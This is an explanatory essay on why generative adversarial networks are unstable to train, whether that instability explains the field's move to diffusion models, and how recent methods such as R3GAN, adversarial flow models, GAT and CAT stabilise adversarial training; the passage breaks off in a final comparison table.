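In the networks of 2018, constraining the discriminator stopped the collapses but lowered the Inception Score, which rewards images that the Inception network classifies confidently and, as a set, into many classes. Mescheder and colleagues had presented the R1 penalty as a way to train stably on ImageNet and recommended a weight of 10. At that weight training was stable, but the score fell by 45%. At weight 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse in these tests, the score still fell by 20%. Dropout, which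 randomly switches off part of the discriminator during training, also prevented collapse, but the best score was 70, compared with about 99 for the full model.

Brock and colleagues also resumed training from weights saved 10,000 or 20,000 updates before a collapse, making one change at a time. Doubling the learning rates caused an immediate collapse, although the same rates were normally safe at the start of training. Lowering only the discriminator's rate also caused an immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's rate could postpone the collapse by more than 100,000 updates, but quality stopped improving. The discriminator stayed stable when they froze the generator, but freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. They concluded that the discriminator has to keep up with the generator,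 and that giving it more updates or a higher learning rate is not enough to keep training stable.

In the end, the BigGAN team let training collapse and used weights saved beforehand. The model was good enough by then, and an unconstrained run that collapsed late produced better images than a constrained run that never collapsed. Someone had to watch for the collapse, because it did not occur at a fixed level of the singular values. ImageNet's size may also have contributed, since BigGANs trained on JFT-300M, a dataset more than a hundred times larger, remained stable for hundreds of thousands of updates.

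## Whether instability explains why the field changed methods

The usual account is that researchers left GANs because training them kept failing. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote in 2021 that GANs are often difficult to train, "collapsing without carefully selected hyperparameters and regularizers". (Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training.) They added that GANs capture less diversity than likelihood-based models, and that these drawbacks make GANs hard to scale and apply to new kinds of data. Diffusion models, they wrote, have a stationary objective, scale easily and cover the data well.

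The computer scientist Tom Goldstein, quoted by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in the essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, argues that GANs are hard to train because their solution is a saddle point, where the loss is lowest in the generator's weights and highest in the discriminator's. He calls the search for one "quite unstable". He grants that simple tricks help, but thinks that training a GAN on a dataset as large and varied as that of DALL·E, OpenAI's text-to-image model, would have been "extremely challenging".

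Ian Goodfellow gives a broader explanation. When he proposed GANs to his fellow students in 2014, they objected that training one network was hard enough without training a second one inside its loop. He told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the objection was fair and is "a lot of why GANs are not the state of the art" today. He thinks later methods replaced GANs because they avoid "this layer of complexity". A second network can require more time and tuning even if training never collapses, so Goodfellow could be right about GANs even if Goldstein is wrong.

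### What the 2021 comparison measured

Dhariwal and Nichol tested their diffusion models on three collections of photographs (bedrooms, horses and cats) and on ImageNet at four resolutions. They reported FID, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, so low recall is a sign of mode dropping). Each cell in the table gives FID, then recall.

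| Dataset | GAN | GAN's result | Diffusion, no guidance | Diffusion, classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms, 256 pixels | StyleGAN | 2.35 / 0.48 | 1.90 / 0.51 | – |
| Horses, 256 | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 / 0.48 | 2.57 / 0.55 | – |
| Cats, 256 | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 / 0.43 | 5.57 / 0.52 | – |
| ImageNet, 64 | BigGAN-deep | 4.06 / 0.48 | 2.07 / 0.63 | – |
| ImageNet, 128 | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 / 0.35 | 5.91 / 0.65 | 2.97 / 0.59 |
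| ImageNet, 256 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 / 0.28 | 10.94 / 0.63 | 4.59 / 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 512 | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 / 0.29 | 23.24 / 0.60 | 7.72 / 0.42 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model barely beat BigGAN-deep on ImageNet at 128 pixels and lost badly at 256 and 512. Another GAN, LOGAN, had already reached an FID of 3.36 at 128 pixels, so the diffusion model needed guidance to beat the best GAN at that size too.

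Architecture also contributed. In trials on ImageNet at 128 pixels, using more attention and better resizing layers together lowered FID from 13.21 to 10.21. Dhariwal and Nichol took the resizing layers from BigGAN. They also kept a normalisation layer similar to one in StyleGAN, and replacing it with the older diffusion design raised FID from 13.06 to 15.08. Some of diffusion's improvement therefore came from GAN research.

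The diffusion models were most clearly ahead on recall. On ImageNet, BigGAN-deep had higher precision at every resolution, for example 0.87 against 0.82 for guided diffusion at 256 pixels. By that measure, its individual images were at least as realistic, but they covered much less of the data. Dhariwal and Nichol give examples of what it left out, such as single flamingos and a tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding it.

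The diffusion models also did not need more computing than GANs to outperform them. Dhariwal and Nichol estimate that BigGAN-deep took 64 to 128 days on one V100 graphics processor at 128 pixels. A guided diffusion model reached a better FID, 5.67, after 63 days. At 256 pixels, one diffusion model generated a small image and another enlarged it. Together they reached 4.93 after 126 days, against an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. These estimates are rough conversions from a different kind of chip, and the best diffusion results took far longer, up to 962 days at 256 pixels.

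The experiment compares finished models, and BigGAN-deep had trained well enough to hold the record, so it didn't lose because its training failed. Instability may still have limited how good it became, since BigGAN's developers had to choose between stopping before a collapse and constraining the discriminator, which lowered quality. But the table doesn't separate the effect of instability from that of mode dropping, which can occur even in a GAN that trains stably.

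### The case that GANs were abandoned

Gwern, writing in late 2022, rejects the usual account. Gwern's essay complains that people who call GANs unstable cite papers from 2016 to 2018, which used small datasets and obsolete networks. It gives four pieces of evidence against them:

- BigGAN was stable on JFT-300M, Google's dataset of 300 million photographs.
- A volunteer group called Tensorfork, to which Gwern belonged, trained GANs in 2020 on about 110 million mixed images without any divergence.
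- Gwern asked on Reddit, on Twitter and among researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none.
- Andrew Brock, BigGAN's first author, told Gwern that he had stopped working on GANs because his interests had changed, not because BigGAN was in trouble.

Gwern's theory is that instability comes from training small models on small datasets, which the discriminator can memorise. If GANs are unstable on a million images and stable on a hundred million, it would be odd for them to become unstable again on a billion.

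The JFT-300M result is the strongest of the four, but Brock and colleagues describe it more cautiously than Gwern does. They used 292 million of the images, report that training stayed stable for "many hundreds of thousands of iterations", and suggest that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the problem. With batches of 2,048 images, one pass through the JFT images takes about 143,000 updates, while one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million takes only about 625. An ImageNet run that collapsed after 165,000 updates had therefore been through the whole dataset hundreds of times, whereas several hundred thousand updates on JFT are only a few passes. The discriminator had little chance to memorise the JFT images, which fits Gwern's theory, but after so few passes the run can't rule out a collapse later in training.

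The samples were not yet good, either. Without truncation, a trick that trades variety for quality, BigGAN's best FID on JFT was 13.75, against 1.94 for real images held out of training. (These scores come from a classifier trained on JFT, so they aren't comparable with ImageNet scores.) But the model had not reached its limit when Brock and colleagues stopped. Doubling the network's width cut FID from 23.48 to 13.75. The last step of that widening lowered it from 18.84 to 13.75, though the same step had brought no benefit on ImageNet.

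Tensorfork's runs are much weaker evidence. By Gwern's own account, its StyleGAN2 was too heavily regularised to fit such varied data and produced "suggestive blobs". Its BigGAN improved steadily, but a bug had set one of the scaling factors to zero at the start, and the run ended far from convergence. The original BigGAN had collapsed on ImageNet when its samples were at their best, so a run that never got that far wasn't exposed to the same risk of collapse. A GAN can also be stable while producing poor images, as BigGAN was under a strong R1 penalty.

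The silence in response to Gwern's question is weak evidence, because researchers seldom publish failed runs. Brock's answer is better evidence, but only about one person. Gwern does show that by 2022 nobody had proved large GANs to be untrainable, but this doesn't show that they were easy to train.

### A GAN trained on billions of images

A better test of Gwern's prediction came within a few months. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN called GigaGAN on two public collections totaling more than two billion captioned images. They started from StyleGAN2 and found that enlarging it soon made training unstable. Adding ordinary attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect one another, often made training collapse. In a smaller trial, a network 5.7 times larger had a worse FID than the original, 34.07 against 29.91. The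 prediction that a sufficiently large dataset would remove the instability therefore failed, at least for StyleGAN2.

The instability was fixable. Kang and colleagues changed how the attention layers compare their inputs, which limited how fast the output could change as the input changed. They also made the discriminator judge images at several scales and trained it to reject real images paired with the wrong caption. After what they call careful tuning, a GAN with one billion parameters trained stably.

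| Model | Type | Parameters | Images seen in training | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1.0 billion | 0.98 billion | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 3.16 billion | 9.62 | 2.9 |
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 5.5 billion | 5.63 billion | 10.39 | – |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 3.0 billion | 15.36 billion | 7.27 | 9.1 |
| Parti, largest version | Autoregressive | 20 billion | 3.69 billion | 7.23 | – |

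Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the fairest comparison for GigaGAN because the two have similar numbers of parameters and took similar amounts of computing to train (6,250 days on one A100 processor for Stable Diffusion and 4,783 for GigaGAN). GigaGAN had a slightly better FID and generated images about 20 times faster. However, the two models used different training data and text encoders, and Kang and colleagues warn against trusting FID here. They found GigaGAN's images less realistic and less faithful to the prompt than DALL·E 2's, even though GigaGAN had the better FID.

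GigaGAN also wasn't a pure test of a co-trained judge, because its generator had a second loss from CLIP, a frozen network that measures how well an image matches a caption. Adding that loss improved FID from 19.18 to 14.88 in the smaller trials. An additional discriminator used CLIP's frozen features as its base.

Researchers have known since March 2023 that a billion-parameter GAN can train stably on web-scale data, using about as much compute as a diffusion model and generating images far faster. They still didn't return to GANs for text-to-image work, so instability can't be the only reason they stayed away, though it may be why they left.

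### The same network trained both ways

Few comparisons of GANs and diffusion models use the same network for both. Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues did so in *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (2024), for the task of turning a small image into a larger, sharper one. They point out that diffusion papers usually compared their models with a very small GAN. The standard one, Real-ESRGAN, has 17 million parameters, while SUPIR, a recent diffusion system, has almost 18 billion.

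Kuznedelev and colleagues trained one architecture, with a little over 600 million parameters, as both a GAN and a diffusion model on the same 17 million images. They trained each version until human raters saw no improvement in three successive checks. The raters compared the two on 244 test images, enlarged from 256 to 1,024 pixels a side, and the GAN had a win rate of 91%. It took 0.24 seconds per image, against 3.2 for the diffusion model with 13 denoising steps. The GAN also learned faster, with little visible change after about 40,000 updates in each of its two stages, while the diffusion model needed up to 620,000.

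The GAN trained without trouble, although Kuznedelev and colleagues used the ordinary 2014 loss with no gradient penalty. This is probably partly because every small image in the training set comes with the correct large one, so the generator can learn from a fixed target as well as from the discriminator. They first trained the generator on the average pixel error alone, a stage they call essential because starting with the adversarial loss produces artefacts, and then kept the pixel error as half of the loss. The discriminator was still important, as raters preferred the final model to the one trained only on pixel error in about 95% of comparisons.

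Super-resolution also hides mode dropping, because the small input image already determines most of the content. Kuznedelev and colleagues suspect that mode dropping could return in tasks that call for varied outputs, but they didn't test this. In early trials, their training settings also didn't transfer to other model sizes.

*SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025) reports a similar but narrower result. Diffusion models about the same size as the GANs did worse than they had in their original benchmarks. In ordinary image generation, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters was only comparable with StyleGAN-XL, which has 166 million. Some of diffusion's apparent superiority therefore came from using larger models.

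### Text, where likelihood never lost

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers also tried to train text generators against discriminators. A GAN trains the generator on its own output, which should remove the mismatch between training and sampling that comes with maximum likelihood.

Text adds a difficulty for GANs because a generator can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The gradient of the discriminator's score therefore doesn't pass back through the choice of words, so most text GANs used reinforcement learning instead. The generator writes a sentence, the discriminator scores it, and the update makes high-scoring sentences more likely.

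Early results seemed good because researchers measured the quality of sentences and often ignored their variety. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues compared models on both by varying a setting called temperature. At each step, a language model scores every possible next word and divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature gives safe, repetitive text, and a high one gives varied text with more errors. Testing a range of temperatures therefore showed the full range of trade-offs between quality and variety that each model offered.

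Maximum likelihood beat the text GANs across that whole range. On news articles, for example, the GAN LeakGAN scored 0.27 for quality, measured by how many of its five-word phrases also occur in real text, and 0.51 for repetition between its own sentences. A likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, with a higher quality score of 0.32 and a lower repetition score of 0.41.

The comparison by Caccia and colleagues gave the GANs an advantage. They built a text GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and tried 300 combinations of settings for it, but only one-sixth as many for the likelihood model. The best GAN runs had the smallest learning rates and long pretraining by maximum likelihood, so adversarial training had changed those models the least. The generator's text became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began. Many published implementations of text GANs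 also suffered from extreme mode dropping.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes ScratchGAN, a text GAN trained without pretraining. It narrowed the gap with maximum likelihood training and scored slightly better on one measure of overall quality and diversity. On another measure, the maximum likelihood model was more diverse.

These results fit the instability account better than any evidence from images does, but they don't isolate instability as the cause. Caccia and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising GANs combined with the fact that gradients can't pass through the choice of words, and their experiments don't separate the two. Text also had a strong alternative to GANs from the start. For images, Goodfellow told Bauman, "we didn't know of a great alternative yet". GANs may have led in images for so long because the competition was weak, in which case the arrival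 of a good competitor explains much of the later change.

### Do GANs scale?

Gwern noted in 2022 that nobody had published a scaling law for GANs, meaning a formula that predicts quality from the amount of computing. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, supplied one. They built the generator and discriminator from transformers, as in current diffusion models, and trained four sizes on ImageNet at 256 pixels. The results followed

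FID ≈ 352,000 · C^(−0.456)

where C is the total training computation in billions of operations. Each doubling of C therefore cut FID by about 27%.

The largest model, GAT-XL, reached an FID of 2.18 with one pass through the network per image, after 60 epochs of training. MeanFlow, the best earlier one-step flow model in the comparison, scored 3.43 after 240 epochs. GAT-XL also had slightly better recall, 0.57 against 0.53 in the paper's measurements, so the GAN was no longer behind on variety. A standard diffusion transformer of similar size scored 2.27 with 500 passes per image, and the best diffusion model in the comparison scored 1.35, also with 500.

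Hyun and colleagues' results bear on instability more directly than any of the earlier comparisons. A diffusion transformer uses the same settings at every size, but when Hyun and colleagues enlarged their GAN without changing the settings, training often diverged. In a wider network, the same learning rate changes the output more at each step, and a GAN tolerates this poorly because both networks are moving. Their remedy is a formula:

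learning rate = base learning rate × (base width / new width)

All four model sizes trained reliably when the learning rate was halved for each doubling of network width. The second-smallest model diverged with the smallest one's learning rate.

The instability persisted in 2025 and still got worse with model size, contrary to Gwern's theory, but it had become easy to manage. The evidence covers one dataset and models of up to about 600 million parameters, and the recipe depends on other recent work, including the loss and gradient penalties of Huang and colleagues and a frozen vision network that helps train the discriminator. Someone choosing a method in 2021 had none of this.

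### Other reasons to change

Timing hurt GANs when image generation moved to text prompts. Researchers had designed most GANs before CLIP made it easy to represent captions, so these models took no prompt or only a class label. Goodfellow remarks that GANs "didn't really participate" much in the era of text prompts. GigaGAN shows that a GAN can generate images from text, but it appeared in 2023, when the public already had DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

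A trained denoiser is also easy to reuse. Because it builds an image over many steps, other people can steer it at each step without retraining it, and Dhariwal and Nichol predicted in 2021 that a version of CLIP could steer it using text. The super-resolution tests show how much reuse can matter. On images that had been artificially damaged as well as shrunk, the GAN of Kuznedelev and colleagues beat the matched diffusion model 66% of the time. Yet it lost about 70% of the time to SUPIR and DiffBIR, which add small trained modules to a large, frozen diffusion model. Those systems are larger and take 18 to 25 seconds per image, so reuse isn't the only difference, but they could draw on knowledge from a model that someone else had already trained.

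GANs are harder to reuse partly because continuing to train one requires the discriminator as well as the generator. According to Gwern, DeepMind released BigGAN's generators but withheld the discriminators. This difficulty comes from having a co-trained judge rather than from instability.

Fashion is the hardest explanation to test. Researchers kept away from GANs after GigaGAN, when the technical reasons for avoiding them had weakened, as we would expect if they were following fashion. But the growing stock of pretrained diffusion models and software would have had the same effect, and would have been a better reason to choose diffusion.

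### How much instability can explain

Instability probably explains much of why laboratories didn't spend their largest budgets on GANs around 2021. A single large run takes thousands of processor-days. If the settings that worked at one size cause training to diverge at the next, the laboratory has to pay for several failed runs to get one good one. Diffusion models avoid that expense. Kang and colleagues encountered this scaling problem with GANs in 2023, as did Hyun and colleagues in 2025, so the evidence for it goes beyond anecdotes from small datasets.

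Instability explains less of why diffusion produced better results in 2021. Those gains came from guidance, better architecture and wider coverage of the data. Stable training alone would probably not have added the flamingos missing from BigGAN-deep's output, since mode dropping persisted in the GAN that Huang and colleagues stabilised. Mode dropping isn't instability, but it does come from training against a discriminator, so it is still a drawback of using a co-trained judge.

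Goodfellow's complaint about complexity fits this evidence better than Goldstein's about the saddle point. The second network made GANs harder to tune and harder to pass on to others, reduced their coverage, and sometimes made them collapse. A firmer answer would need both methods trained on text-to-image generation with the same network, data and budget, with every failed run counted. Among the comparisons here, only the one on text reports the tuning effort on both sides, and in it the GANs did worse despite six times as many attempts.

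## How far adversarial training has been made stable

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers mostly tried to stabilise GANs by limiting the discriminator. The Wasserstein GAN (2017) dropped the logarithms from the loss and capped how steeply the discriminator's score could change from one image to the next. This was meant to give the generator a useful gradient even when the discriminator separated real and generated images perfectly. WGAN-GP replaced the cap with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer of the discriminator so that it can't enlarge differences in its input. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), a method for one-step text-to-image generation, still uses it. Mescheder and colleagues found that neither Wasserstein method always converges, even near the right answer, if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. The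 R1 penalty does converge there because it pushes the slope towards 0, whereas a slope of 1 keeps moving a generator that has nothing left to correct. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, names adding noise to the training images as one other remedy that ensures such convergence. StyleGAN2 (2020) worked well, but it combined R1 with about ten other devices, such as noise injected inside the generator and a statistic that shows the discriminator how much the images in a batch vary, and few people could say which of them it needed.

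### A paired loss

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced R3GAN in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, hoping to replace these devices with a loss whose behaviour they could analyse. An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. R3GAN uses a loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, which compares a real image x with a generated image y. If s is the discriminator's raw score, its loss is

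average of log(1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y))))

The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the real image above its generated partner, and the generator is trained to raise it. If the real image scores 2 and the generated one 0, the pair contributes 0.127. If both score 2, it contributes 0.693. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it isn't enough for the generator to move all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake.

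Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that the paired loss has no local minima in which the generator drops modes. In the earlier example with two real points, x₁ and x₂, both generated points start on x₁, and one has to move to x₂. The table gives the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator.

| Position of the two generated points | Classic loss | Paired loss, fixed partners | Paired loss, random partners |
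|---|---|---|---|
| Both on x₁ | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on x₁, the other on its way to x₂ | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| One on each | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Under the classic loss, the moving point has to pass through a worse position. The paired loss removes this obstacle if each generated point keeps the same real partner, because the loss then stays level along the path before it falls. But actual training draws new pairs for every batch, and averaging over all possible pairs brings the obstacle back. The experiments therefore support the paired loss more strongly than the argument about local minima does. Huang and colleagues also caution that gradient descent may not find a downhill path even if one exists.

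The paired loss doesn't prevent cycling either. In the two-number game of Mescheder and colleagues, it differs from the classic loss only by a constant, so the networks circle the answer exactly as they do with the classic loss. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) reports that relativistic GANs, which include those trained with the paired loss, were generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. On handwritten digits, one relativistic GAN had an average FID of 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3 across repeated runs and samples, so some runs must have gone far worse than others.

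### Why R3GAN needs both penalties

R3GAN gets its stability from R1 and R2 together. Huang and colleagues tested both losses on StackedMNIST, with R1 alone and with both penalties, in a small network without normalisation layers. They used a pretrained digit classifier to count the kinds of image the generator produced and to measure how unevenly it produced them, as a KL divergence that is zero when all kinds are equally common.

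| Loss | Penalties | Kinds produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Paired | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With R1 alone, the slope of the discriminator's score at generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues tried R1 weights from 0.1 to 100 with the paired loss, and none prevented this. Adding R2 stopped the divergence under either loss, and using the paired loss together with R2 also stopped the mode dropping.

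One explanation is that the penalties act like added noise. Earlier work had shown that, for the classic loss, R1 is roughly equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the real images, and R2 to adding it to the generated ones. If real and generated images lie on thin sheets, as Arjovsky and Bottou argued, noise thickens both sheets so that they overlap. The discriminator then can't separate them perfectly, and its score has a slope between them. Thickening only the real sheet helps less. Huang and colleagues did not extend the proof to the paired loss, but they observed that with both penalties the discriminator's slope tends to be about equally large at real and generated images, even early in training. Other researchers had found that the two slopes become unequal when a discriminator starts to memorise its training data.

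The penalties also have to act at every step. StyleGAN2 saved computation by applying its penalty once every several batches. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight batches, quality fell slightly on photographs, but training failed completely on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional test problems.

### What local convergence proves

Huang and colleagues prove that the paired loss converges locally with either the R1 or R2 penalty. If both networks start close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, each step of gradient descent shrinks the distance to it by at least a constant factor. To prove this, they take a linear approximation of the training updates at the equilibrium and check its eigenvalues, which determine whether a small displacement grows, circles or shrinks. In the two-number game, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary without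 a penalty, so the networks circle the equilibrium, but adding either penalty gives the eigenvalues negative real parts, which makes the networks spiral inwards.

The theorem's assumptions about the two networks are much the same as those in the theorem for the classic loss. It doesn't specify how close "close enough" is, or how small the learning rate has to be. It also describes plain gradient descent on exact averages, while real training uses small random batches and an optimiser that rescales each update.

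Local convergence doesn't guarantee that a training run will succeed. In the StackedMNIST test, the paired loss with R1 alone diverged even though it satisfies the theorem's conditions. The evidence that R2 helps early in training, far from any equilibrium, is experimental. It is also unclear whether successful GANs end up near an equilibrium, since Farnia and Ozdaglar found that three standard GANs could produce good images without reaching one. Local convergence is still a reasonable requirement, because a training method without it may leave the right answer after finding it.

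### Results and remaining tuning

Huang and colleagues then tested the effect of removing StyleGAN2's tricks, using 256-pixel photographs of faces. In short runs, the full StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52. Removing the tricks raised this to 12.46, but training stayed stable with the classic loss and R1 alone, so R1's failure on StackedMNIST doesn't carry over to every dataset and network. The new loss lowered the FID to 11.65, and modern network layers lowered it to 7.05, so most of the improvement came from the architecture. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss let them change the architecture so freely. This is plausible, but they didn't test the new layers with the old loss.

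Longer runs gave these results, with one pass per image for both GANs and 79 for EDM, a carefully tuned diffusion model.

| Dataset | R3GAN's FID | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | StyleGAN2, 3.78 |
| FFHQ faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | EDM, 2.39 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | EDM, 2.23 |

R3GAN still covers slightly less of the data than diffusion models do. Its recall on ImageNet at 64 pixels is 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, so the paired loss closed most of the gap on this varied dataset.

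The recipe is simpler than StyleGAN2's, but each dataset still needed its own settings. The final weight of the two penalties varies 3,000-fold, from 0.005 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on faces at 256 pixels. In every run the weight starts at ten times its final value, when real and generated images differ most, and falls during an early phase in which several other settings also change. A common default for one optimiser setting made the ImageNet runs unstable. So did a 16-bit number format, which "crippled" training until Huang and colleagues switched to another 16-bit format. They report no error bars because each run takes days or weeks, so it isn't known how often the recipe fails from a different random start. They also say they have not verified how it scales to ImageNet at higher resolutions or to large text-to-image models.

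### Fixing the route from noise to image

The same loss and penalties failed when Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied them to a standard diffusion transformer, the kind of network most current image models use. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, they attribute the failure to the adversarial loss, which requires the generator's outputs to match the data as a set but doesn't determine which random input should produce which image. Many assignments are equally good, so the generator can keep drifting among them while the discriminator keeps adjusting.

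Suppose again that the data are +1 and −1 in equal parts, and that the generator's input z is a single Gaussian number. The three rules below all produce exactly the right data, so a discriminator that receives only the outputs can't distinguish between the rules.

| Rule | Average squared distance from input to output |
|---|---|
| Positive z becomes +1, negative z becomes −1 | 0.40 |
| z within 0.67 of zero becomes +1, the rest become −1 | 2.00 |
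| Positive z becomes −1, negative z becomes +1 | 3.60 |

Lin and colleagues add this distance to the generator's loss. With G(z) for the output and n for the number of values in it, the added term is

transport cost = average of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n

For the comparison to make sense, the random input must have as many values as the output. Brenier's theorem then guarantees that exactly one assignment both reproduces the data and has the lowest cost. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned different assignments from different random starts, while the new method learned the same one each time.

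The table compares generators of 130 million parameters, each trained for 20 epochs on ImageNet at 256 pixels, with different weights for the transport cost and for the R1 and R2 penalties. Each FID is an average of two runs.

| Weight of R1 and R2 | No transport cost | Cost weight 0.1 | Cost weight 0.2 | Cost weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 178 | 60 | 70 | 178 |
| 0.25 | 175 | 55 | 54 | 157 |
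| 0.5 | 172 | 74 | 58 | 62 |

Without the transport cost, training diverged at every penalty weight, which is strong evidence that the cost stabilises this network. It is weaker evidence that drift is why GANs in general are hard to train, because R3GAN trains convolutional networks without a transport cost. Too high a weight on the cost stops the generator from matching the data, because the cost is lowest when the generator returns the noise unchanged.

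For that reason, Lin and colleagues reduce the weight as training proceeds. Over 100 epochs, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.01 gave 8.51. Lowering it to zero was almost as good, at 8.69. The weighted term seems to matter mainly early on, when the generator settles on an assignment, and the adversarial loss seems nearly sufficient on its own after that.

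Their largest standard model reached a one-step FID of 2.38. A deeper version, which runs the image through the same 28 transformer layers four times for an effective depth of 112, reached 1.94 without any training signal at the intermediate stages. It slightly outperformed a model of ordinary depth that used the same total computation to generate images in four steps. This suggests that too little depth had limited one-step generators as much as the lack of a good training method. The 2.38 depended partly on a separately trained, frozen classifier that rewarded the generator for producing recognisable members of the requested class. With neither the classifier nor the random alterations to the discriminator's images, the FID was 3.98. Flow matching without guidance scored 8.30 in the same setting, using 250 passes.

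The training took a lot of computation and needed supervision. The model with an FID of 2.38 took 1.88 times the training computation of AlphaFlow, a one-step flow model with an FID of 2.81. The transport cost also doesn't solve vanishing gradients. When progress stalled, Lin and colleagues restored the discriminator from an earlier point in training, which they chose by testing a few saved versions by hand. In the late phase, they also replaced the generator's weights after each epoch with a running average of its past weights. For the largest standard model, FID was 5.88 at the end of the initial phase, fell to 4.81 with the averaged weights and a lower learning rate, and fell to 3.98 once they also reset the discriminator and lowered the rate again. The resets worked "surprisingly well", but a method is not yet dependable if someone has to notice a stall and pick a replacement discriminator.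 Lin and colleagues expect that an automatic schedule could do this instead.

### Larger transformer GANs

A transformer GAN can train without a transport cost. Hyun and colleagues did this in 2025 with GAT, the model that reached an FID of 2.18 and followed a scaling law. GAT uses R3GAN's paired loss and an approximation of both penalties that takes less computation. The program adds a little noise to an image and penalises the change in the discriminator's score, rather than calculating the slope. The generator trains on the adversarial loss alone.

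Several differences might explain why GAT trained when the transformers of Lin and colleagues diverged. Each layer in GAT starts with only a small effect, and the model gets extra feedback inside the generator. Its discriminator also learns to match the features of DINOv2, a frozen vision network, on real images. The penalty weight may matter too, since Lin and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.5 and a successor to GAT uses 1.0. But without the transport cost, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed their results, so a stronger penalty alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Nobody has removed GAT's modifications one by one to find out which prevent divergence in a standard transformer.

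The extra feedback addresses a different problem from divergence. In a plain transformer generator, the early layers did so little that removing them hardly changed the images. Hyun and colleagues had the generator produce intermediate pictures at several depths, added noise to them, most heavily to the earliest ones, and gave them all to the discriminator. An early layer then only has to get the coarse structure that survives the noise right. This improved the FID throughout training.

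Some results suggest that the recipe also works under new conditions. GAT-XL reached an FID of 4.04 at 512 pixels after 15 epochs, close to its 4.02 at 256 pixels after 20. With batches four times larger and a standard adjustment of the learning rate, the smallest GAT reached about the same FID in a quarter as many updates (15.86, against 15.27 with the usual batches). Training also stayed stable when only one network was enlarged, and enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, the opposite of what one would expect if a stronger discriminator always left the generator without a gradient.

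In May 2026, the same group published a larger run in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026). Their model, CAT, whose largest generator has 960 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 pixels with one pass, after 60 epochs. The strongest one-step flow model in their comparison, iMF-XL, scored 1.72 after 800 epochs and used about 17 times as much training computation.

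Hyun and colleagues kept CAT's discriminator at 96 million parameters for every generator, though the largest generator has ten times as many. They also used the same learning rate throughout and found training stable, whereas GAT had needed a lower rate for wider networks. The small discriminator saved computation, but a larger one improved the medium-sized generator's FID at 12 epochs from 5.11 to 4.28.

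CAT also generates intermediate images, at four resolutions, and the discriminator judges each resolution separately. Hyun and colleagues found that the intermediate images often had little to do with the final one. The small and large images could each look real but show different things, and the later layers' capacity then went into redrawing the image. To fix this, they added a second generator loss, a weighted squared difference between each intermediate output and the final output. For the smallest generator, it lowered the FID after 20 epochs from 5.43 to 4.06. They also tried giving the discriminator all the resolutions together so that it could detect mismatches. The results were far worse, apparently because the discriminator started to judge how well the images matched and gave less weight to whether each looked real.

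These GANs are competitive with the best one-step generators but have no clear lead. *CrossFlow* (2026) describes a flow model that reaches an FID of 1.62 in one step with less than half as many parameters, although its training includes a GAN loss. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) describes a one-step generator that outperformed every released ImageNet model on a measure combining 14 vision networks. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an FID of 1.11 using a few steps instead of one. FID is also less reliable when training uses pretrained features, as in GAT and CAT.

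### A steadier judge or a second objective

R3GAN and GAT train the generator only on the adversarial objective, so their success is the best evidence that training against a co-trained judge can be made stable. Adversarial flow models also use a well-regularised judge, but with a standard transformer, training became stable only when the generator had a second objective that didn't depend on the judge.

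| System | Second objective for the generator | Does its target move? | Without the second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3GAN | None | – | – |
| GAT | None | – | – |
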